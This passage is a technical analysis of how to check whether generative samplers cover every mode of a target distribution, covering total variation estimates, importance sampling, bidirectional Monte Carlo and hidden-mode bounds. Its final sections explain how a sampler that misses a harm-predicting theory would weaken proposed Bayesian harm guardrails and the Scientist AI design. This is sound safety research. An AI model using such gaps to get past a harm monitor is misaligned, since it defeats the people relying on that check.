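TV can be written as the total excess probability, because the probability that some objects gain is exactly what others lose:

TV = Σ max(0, P_T(x) − R(x)/Z) = E_sampler[max(0, 1 − R(x)/(Z·P_T(x)))].

The second form is an average over the sampler's own output. It accounts for missing modes without sampling them, because the probability they lack appears as excess probability on other objects. In the four-mode example, every object the sampler produces has four times its correct probability, so the average is 1 − 1/4 = 0.75, which is the true TV.

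Each term lies between 0 and 1, so 10,000 draws give a standard error of at most 0.005, however large the space is. If P_T(x) is hard to calculate, the same formula works on paths:

TV ≤ E_sampler[max(0, 1 − e^(−δ))],

where δ is the residual calculated with the true Z. This gives an upper limit because two distributions over paths can differ even when the distributions over finished objects agree.

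Problems with a known Z are therefore useful tests even when they have too many objects to list. For example, in the task of choosing 64 elements from 128, the formula would give a TV of almost exactly 1 for the sampler that alternates between two complementary sets.

Replacing Z with the learned estimate can make the formula miss a collapse. The collapsed four-mode sampler has learned a quarter of the true total, so each term becomes 1 − 1 = 0. An estimate that is too low can hide missing modes, but it cannot make TV look larger than it is. If the rewards of known objects add up to more than the learned Z, the estimate is too low. Any lower bound on Z also gives a lower bound on TV. Showing that coverage is good requires an upper bound on Z, which is much harder to obtain.

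The structure of a reward can sometimes provide an upper limit on Z. Larouche and Durand study submodular rewards, which have diminishing returns, like the scoring rule in submodular replay. In their graph tasks, the reward of a set of vertices is the share of the graph's vertices adjacent to at least one of them. If vertex a alone scores 0.3 and the set {b, c} scores 0.5, the set {a, b, c} can score at most 0.8. Adding up such limits for every object would give the limit on Z.

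For these rewards, a cruder upper limit on Z takes only one reward calculation per element, because a set's score is never more than the sum of its elements' separate scores. If the limit is 10 percent above the true Z, it overstates TV by at most 0.09. The limit is looser when the elements' neighbours overlap heavily, since the separate scores then count the same vertices several times. A comparable limit cannot be derived for a reward without known structure.

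### Estimating Z by importance sampling

Importance sampling estimates Z from the sampler's own output. Each object x gets the weight w = R(x)/P_T(x), and the average weight is

E_sampler[R(x)/P_T(x)] = Σ R(x) = Z.

This holds for any sampler that gives every rewarded object a positive probability. But the average may depend on events too rare to appear in a real sample.

Suppose the sampler gives one half of the target a total probability of 10^−6 and reproduces the other half correctly. The chance that 10,000 draws all miss the neglected half is (1 − 10^−6)^10,000, or 99 percent. If they all miss it, every weight equals Z/2, so the estimate is Z/2 with no visible variation.

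The usual warning sign is a low effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², which falls when a few draws have much larger weights than the rest. Here all the weights are equal, so the effective sample size is 10,000, the best possible value. With the estimate, the TV formula gives 0, but the true TV is 0.5.

In the remaining 1 percent of runs, at least one draw comes from the neglected half. Its weight is 500,000 times Z, which raises the estimate to about 50 times Z and lowers the effective sample size to about 1. The estimate is unbiased because these rare high values balance the many low ones. The effective sample size drops only after a draw has reached the missing region, when the problem is already visible.

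Drawing more samples helps once there are close to a million, but nobody knows beforehand how many are needed. If the neglected half had probability 10^−12, a billion samples would still have a 99.9 percent chance of missing it entirely. Repeating the estimate would give the same answer, so agreement between runs is not evidence that the estimate is right.

### Tests that use samples from the target

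Exact samples from the target remove this blind spot because they come from each mode in the correct proportion. If a sampler has lost a fraction q of the target, m independent target samples all miss that part with probability (1 − q)^m. Ten samples are enough to detect the loss of half the target with 99.9 percent probability, but about 300 are needed to detect the loss of 1 percent with 95 percent probability.

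They also give an estimate of Z from the other direction. Averaging P_T(x)/R(x) over the target gives

E_target[P_T(x)/R(x)] = Σ P_T(x)/Z = 1/Z.

In the four-mode example, a quarter of the target samples come from the mode that the sampler kept, and the rest add almost nothing to the average. The average is therefore a quarter of what the kept mode alone would give, so the estimate of Z is correctly four times larger.

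A more stable test averages logarithms, which prevents a few enormous ratios from dominating. Let P* be the distribution over paths under a correct sampler, and let ℓ(τ) = log[R(x)·P_B(τ|x)/P_F(τ)]. Then

E_sampler[ℓ] = log Z − KL(P_F‖P*),

E_target[ℓ] = log Z + KL(P*‖P_F).

Because a Kullback-Leibler divergence is never negative, the average over the sampler's own paths gives a lower bound on log Z. The average over paths sampled from the target gives an upper bound, called the forward-divergence bound. The gap between the two averages is the sum of the two divergences, and TV is at most half the square root of that gap. A gap of 0.04 therefore guarantees a TV of at most 0.1, apart from sampling error.

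If each object has a single path, the lower limit for the sampler that neglects half its target is 0.7 below log Z, and the upper limit is 6.2 above it. The gap of 6.9 reveals the failure that importance sampling missed. A few target samples are enough to show this, because about half of them come from the neglected region, where ℓ is about 13.8 higher than elsewhere.

Bidirectional Monte Carlo narrows the range for Z when the sampler itself is too inaccurate to give useful limits. It uses a series of distributions that lead gradually from an easy one to the target, for example R(x)^β with β rising from 0 to 1. At β = 0 every object is equally likely, and the total is simply the number of objects. The estimate runs in both directions:

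- A forward run starts with a random object. At each stage it multiplies a running weight by the increase in R(x)^β, then changes the object by a few Markov chain steps suited to the new β. The average weight times the number of objects is Z. Runs that miss modes make the estimate too low.
- A reverse run starts with an exact target sample and goes through the stages backwards. Its average inverse weight gives 1/Z, so a typical estimate of Z is too high.

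If the two estimates nearly agree, Z probably lies close to both. The chance that a forward estimate exceeds Z by a factor of k is at most 1/k, and the same limit applies to a reverse estimate that is too low by that factor. The value of Z can then go into the formula for TV.

A reverse run has to start from an exact sample. Without one, it can miss the same modes as the forward run, and the two estimates can agree on a value that is far too low. A long Markov chain doesn't guarantee such a sample, because it may never have crossed from one mode to another.

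In Bayesian problems, simulated data can supply exact samples from the posterior over networks. A researcher draws a network and its parameters from the prior, then generates a data set from them. The network is then an exact sample from the posterior given that data set, provided that the reward uses the same prior and likelihood. Each data set supplies only one such sample, so a sampler that misses half the posterior probability can still generate that network half the time. A method that always misses half would pass this test on 20 independent data sets only about once in a million. Repeating the test this way evaluates the training method across simulated problems, but it does not supply an exact sample from a real data set's posterior.

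## Why coverage cannot be verified in open-ended hypothesis spaces

The strongest tests of coverage need exact samples from the target, the true value of Z, or at least an upper bound on Z. Researchers usually have none of these when the objects are computer programs, natural-language explanations, or causal theories. For example, nobody can list every theory that might explain a data set or sample one from the true posterior.

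Many such problems have an upper limit on Z, but it is far too loose to use. A theory's reward is its prior probability times its likelihood, the probability it gives to the data. A common prior halves with every extra bit needed to state the theory. Suppose the best theory found so far takes 40 bits and gives the data a probability of 2^−1000, so its reward is 2^−1040. Even if the unexamined theories have a total prior of only 2^−50, they might predict the data perfectly and so could add up to 2^−50 to Z, which is 2^990 times the best known reward.

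One hypothesis can also have many wordings. Suppose two theories explain the data equally well, one in 20 bits and the other in 30. The prior makes the shorter one 1,024 times as probable. But if the longer one has 1,024 equivalent wordings of 30 bits each, a sampler that treats every text as a separate object should produce the two theories equally often. Miscounted symmetries cause a similar error with molecules, which a formula corrects. We have no such formula for the number of wordings, and no general method can even decide whether two programs always produce the same output.

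What counts as a mode in an open-ended hypothesis space is a matter of judgement. "Rain wet the lawn" and "the lawn is wet because it rained" express the same explanation, but "it rained at dawn and wet the lawn" could be a variant or a separate mode. So two researchers could count different numbers of modes in the same output.

### A mode that no search can rule out

Even when the objects are distinct and easy to list, a search can miss half the target. Suppose there are N objects, all with a reward of 1 except one with a reward of N − 1. The rewards sum to 2(N − 1), so that one object holds exactly half of the target probability. Suppose also that it is equally likely to be any of the N. A procedure that calculates at most q rewards then finds it with probability at most q/N, however it chooses which objects to try:

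- Until the procedure reaches the hidden object, every reward it calculates is 1. It therefore makes the same choices as it would if every object had a reward of 1.
- With its random numbers fixed, those choices form a list of at most q objects. The hidden object is on that list with probability at most q/N.
- The limit is the same for every set of random numbers, so it also holds on average.

With 2^40 objects, about 1.1 trillion, a billion reward calculations have a 0.09 percent chance of finding the hidden object. An even chance would take 550 billion calculations. With 2^80 objects, a billion calculations would find it about once in 10^15 attempts. Using a larger network or training longer on the same rewards does not change these odds.

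The same argument limits any test of a finished sampler. A sampler that gives every object equal probability is correct if every reward is 1, but its TV is almost 0.5 if there is a hidden object. A test that calculates q rewards gets the same values in both cases unless it reaches the hidden object. When q is one billion, a test that accepts the sampler 95 percent of the time when it is correct also accepts it at least 94.9 percent of the time when there is a hidden object, averaged over which object is hidden.

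A single exact sample from the target would be the hidden object half the time, whereas importance sampling would almost always miss the object and estimate Z at half its true value.

### What structure must provide

The usual reply is that real rewards have structure, so a network can generalize from the good objects it has seen to others that share their parts. Atanackovic and Bengio tested how much networks rely on this structure in their space of 72,296 small graphs. When they trained networks to predict the true rewards, the error fell from the start. When they shuffled the rewards among the graphs, the error stayed flat for a long time before falling, which suggests the network was memorizing graphs one by one. Networks learned the correct forward policy for the shuffled rewards slowly but without a flat stretch, so the structure of the space itself also helps.

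They also found that skewing the rewards towards high values had little effect on how well networks learned these tasks. The rule's complexity seems to matter more than the distribution of rewards, although they note that sparser rewards make exploration harder.

The networks that learned by copying the correct forward policy are weaker evidence of generalization because, as Atanackovic and Bengio acknowledge, their training values contained information about the held-out graphs. The correct flow into a partial graph is the sum of contributions from every graph that can be built from it, including held-out graphs. In the hidden-object example, if 40 binary choices build each object, the branch that contains the hidden object carries three quarters of the correct flow at the first choice. A network that copied the correct flows would find the object almost immediately, but real training has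 no access to those flows.

The reply holds only if the rewards already seen at least roughly determine the rewards of the missed modes, and the network learns that pattern rather than another that fits the same data. The sampler must also turn good reward predictions into the right probabilities, which the offline samplers of Atanackovic and Bengio often failed to do.

Structure in the reward function can greatly reduce the number of rewards needed to determine the rest. Suppose the log reward of an object built from 40 binary choices is a constant plus a separate contribution from each choice. Then 41 rewards determine all 1.1 trillion, and Z follows from a short formula. If choices can also interact, more rewards are needed.

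| Largest group of choices that can interact | Rewards that determine all the others |
|---|---|
| 1 (no interaction) | 41 |
| 2 | 821 |
| 3 | 10,701 |
| 4 | 102,091 |
| 40 | 1.1 trillion |

But the data cannot confirm that the structure holds everywhere. A reward could follow the rule for pairs on every object except one, and the 821 rewards would almost certainly not include that exception, even with a billion more added. Confidence in the rule has to come from knowledge of the problem, such as the physics of how a molecule binds.

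Some real hypotheses are hidden in this way. Suppose 100 bits of data came from a good pseudorandom generator, a program that turns a short seed into a random-looking sequence. With a 40-bit seed, there are 2^40 theories of the form "the seed was s". The right one predicts all 100 bits, while a wrong one typically gets about half of them wrong, however similar its seed. If the bits were instead coin tosses, the data would have a probability of 2^−100. Even after a 40-bit penalty for stating the seed, the right theory is about 2^60 times as probable as the coin-toss theory. Yet scoring a billion wrong seeds gives a network almost no information about which seed is right. Many scientific theories are easier to find, because a partly correct theory often predicts better than chance.

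### Checks that catch some of the failures

A researcher can write down plausible hypotheses, keep them out of training and calculate the probability that the sampler assigns to each. The ratio between the probabilities of any two of these planted hypotheses should match the ratio of their rewards. Passing this test does not put an upper bound on how much of the target the sampler misses, because planted hypotheses are not random draws from the target, as exact samples would be. They are also ideas that people have already had. If the sampler is built on a language model, the pretraining data probably included many similar ideas, so the sampler may do better on planted hypotheses than on unfamiliar theories.

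The total number of modes can be estimated from the overlap between independent runs, a method ecologists use to count animals. If two runs find 100 modes each and 50 of these are the same, the estimated total is 100 × 100/50 = 200. The estimate assumes that every mode is equally easy to find. Suppose there are 1,000 modes, of which 200 are easy to find, and each run finds half of the easy ones and none of the rest. The runs would still produce these numbers, and the estimate would miss 800 modes. If the runs phrase the same hypothesis differently, the overlap looks too small and the estimate is too high.

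The Good-Turing method estimates the chance that the next draw will be something new by dividing the number of objects drawn exactly once by the total number of draws. This chance depends on the sampler's own distribution, not on the target. In the arithmetic task of Wang and colleagues, the model trained with trajectory balance and standard replay produced only about 5 different expressions equal to 24 in 6,400 draws. Even if each appeared only once, the estimated chance of a new one would be below 0.1 percent. That estimate is right about the sampler, but the model had missed almost all the solutions.

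Long Markov chains fail to find the hidden object for the same reason as any other search. Suppose a researcher runs a thousand Metropolis-Hastings chains for a million steps each, and each step proposes a random object. There is a 99.9 percent chance that none of the chains reaches the hidden object. The chains would then agree with one another and pass the Gelman-Rubin test. Starting one chain at the hidden object would expose the problem, because that chain would hardly ever leave, but the researcher would have to know the object already.

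Testing on simulated data with known answers works well when the prior produces realistic problems. A prior over all programs does not produce them, because it favours very short programs, and any particular 40-bit theory would turn up about once in a trillion draws. Researchers can write more interesting theories and simulate data from those, but then the test covers only the kinds of theory they chose, and the process behind the real data may be unlike any of them.

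### The arithmetic test

When a small version of the task has a complete list of answers, researchers can identify every solution a model misses, including ones nobody thought to look for. The arithmetic task Expr24 is such a test for language models. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a model with about a billion parameters to write expressions of three to nine tokens from digits and the four basic operations. They drew 6,400 expressions from each trained model and ran every experiment with three random seeds.

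The model with only about 5 different solutions had an accuracy of 100 percent, to the precision reported, so without the list it would have looked like a complete success.

The reported coverage scores divide the number of different correct expressions by the number of draws or the length of the list, whichever is smaller. The highest score, 0.816, is 5,221 expressions divided by 6,400 draws, not the share of all solutions that the model found. The list must be longer than 6,400. Five nonzero digits joined by plus signs, with at most one minus sign, already give 9,060 expressions equal to 24. The best method that did not train on the list produced 1,337 different solutions, less than 15 percent of this partial count.

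The training reward multiplies the original language model's probability for an expression by about e^50 if the answer is correct, so the target is not uniform over the list either. A correct sampler would produce some solutions far more often than others, and the number of different solutions it should produce in 6,400 draws is unknown. The model trained on the complete list used the same loss and produced about 5,200 different solutions, so the two models cannot both be close to the target.

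The divergences that Wang and colleagues report do not show which model is closer to the target. They compare how often each token appears at each position, using only the correct outputs and giving every expression on the list equal weight, so a model with 94 percent wrong answers could get a low divergence of 0.29. Because each expression has only one path, a stricter test could use the list to calculate both the target probability and the model's probability for every correct expression. This would give the TV almost exactly.

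Even an exact score would apply only to expressions of up to nine tokens. Theories in ordinary language may take thousands of tokens, and the modes among them may be much further apart.

### Two AI safety proposals that rely on a posterior over theories

Missed hypotheses matter for AI safety when a system's estimate of danger depends on which theories it includes. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, study a guardrail that would block an AI system's action if the probability of harm might be too high. Because the true theory of the world is unknown, they look for an upper limit on the probability of harm under that theory.

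The first result assumes that the observations are independent draws from one distribution, that the possible theories are distinct and countable, and that the true theory has a positive prior. The posterior then converges to the true theory. With enough data, the theory with the highest product of posterior and predicted harm gives an upper bound on the true probability of harm. The result does not establish how much data is enough.

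The second result holds even when observations are not independent. It concerns the set formed by ranking theories by posterior and keeping each one whose posterior is at least α times the combined posterior of itself and all theories ranked above it. If α is smaller than δ times the true theory's prior, the true theory always stays in this set with probability at least 1 − δ. While it does, the highest harm prediction in the set is an upper limit on the true theory's harm prediction. Here is an example with α = 0.05.

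| Theory | Posterior | Combined posterior so far | Kept | Predicted probability of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.60 | yes | 0.01 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.90 | yes | 0.02 |
| C | 0.08 | 0.98 | yes | 0.90 |
| D | 0.02 | 1.00 | no | 1.00 |

Theory C sets the upper limit on harm at 0.90. If a collapsed sampler never produces C, the limit falls to 0.02 and the guardrail allows the action. The estimate from averaging over the theories also falls, though less, from 0.10 to 0.03.

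In an open-ended space, the set may have to include extremely improbable theories. If the true theory takes 40 bits, its prior is 2^−40, and a guarantee with 95 percent confidence needs α below 4.5 × 10^−14. If the leading theory has a posterior of 0.5, the set could contain up to 15 trillion theories. A sampler would have to find theories that even a correct sampler might draw only once in 20 trillion attempts.

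Both results describe the exact posterior. Bengio and colleagues say that approximating the cautious set is "much more difficult" than approximating the posterior alone, and they list the effect of approximation errors as an open problem. They expect neural samplers could make the posterior tractable, citing work on causal structures and language models. Their experiment had only 1,024 possible theories, so they could update the posterior exactly. It therefore tests how cautious the bounds are, but not what happens when a sampler misses a theory. With α near 0, the guardrail rejected almost every action, and with α near 1, it rarely intervened and the agent often came to harm.

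*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) describes a larger system, Scientist AI, that would answer questions without pursuing goals of its own. A world model would generate causal theories in proportion to their posterior probability, and a second network, the inference machine, would answer questions by averaging over those theories. The paper names GFlowNets as one way to train both parts.

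The paper claims that this kind of training pushes the model "to cover all the plausible hypotheses", whereas ordinary training may settle on one explanation when several fit equally well. This is true at the optimum of the training objective, but a collapsed GFlowNet was trained on the same objective. The paper also claims that more computation reliably improves accuracy and that the answers converge to the correct probabilities in the limit. This is compatible with the hidden-object result, because an endless search eventually reaches every object. But with 2^80 objects, a thousand times more computation raises the chance of finding the hidden one only from about 10^−15 to 10^−12.

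*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* acknowledges that a real network will only approximate the best solution, and suggests confidence intervals to estimate the error. Intervals based on the theories the model has sampled would leave out the effect of any theory it missed. The inference machine could have the same gap, since the plan is to train it largely on data the world model generates.

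The paper says that such methods had so far handled only short theories in narrow fields, and that researchers had yet to show that the methods could scale. Experiments by Wang and colleagues in 2026 suggest that a larger network alone does not prevent collapse. They trained language models with 3, 8 and 32 billion parameters to write molecules of up to ten tokens. With trajectory balance, the average length was about three tokens at every model size, compared with six to eight for their own loss, RapTB. Because these molecules are so short, the results provide little evidence about full scientific theories.

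### When a few theories are enough

A cautious decision may not require the whole posterior. Bengio and colleagues compare the theories to a committee in which one unknown member is right. If the system follows the most worried credible member, it needs only one credible theory that predicts harm, and the theories' exact probabilities matter much less.

Suppose theories that predict harm hold 30 percent of the posterior. A correct sampler has a probability of about 10^−31 of missing them all in 200 draws. A faulty sampler that gives them only 3 percent has just a 0.2 percent chance of missing them all, but one that gives them one in a million has a 99.98 percent chance. The rule still works when the proportions are wrong, as long as the samples include the alarming theory or another that predicts the same danger.

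The system can also search directly for theories that predict harm, using the posterior times the predicted harm as its reward. Theory C in the table should then make up 69 percent of the output instead of 8 percent. Finding such a theory is useful evidence, because its prior and likelihood show how plausible it is compared with the others. Failing to find one is only weak evidence that none exists, because the higher reward has no effect until the search reaches the theory.

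Bengio and colleagues suggest working with partial explanations, like the stories people tell before a risky decision about what could go wrong, which could make a complete search possible again. If such a story takes 20 bits to describe instead of 40, there are about a million to check instead of a trillion. How to turn partial explanations into a valid limit on harm is another of their open problems.
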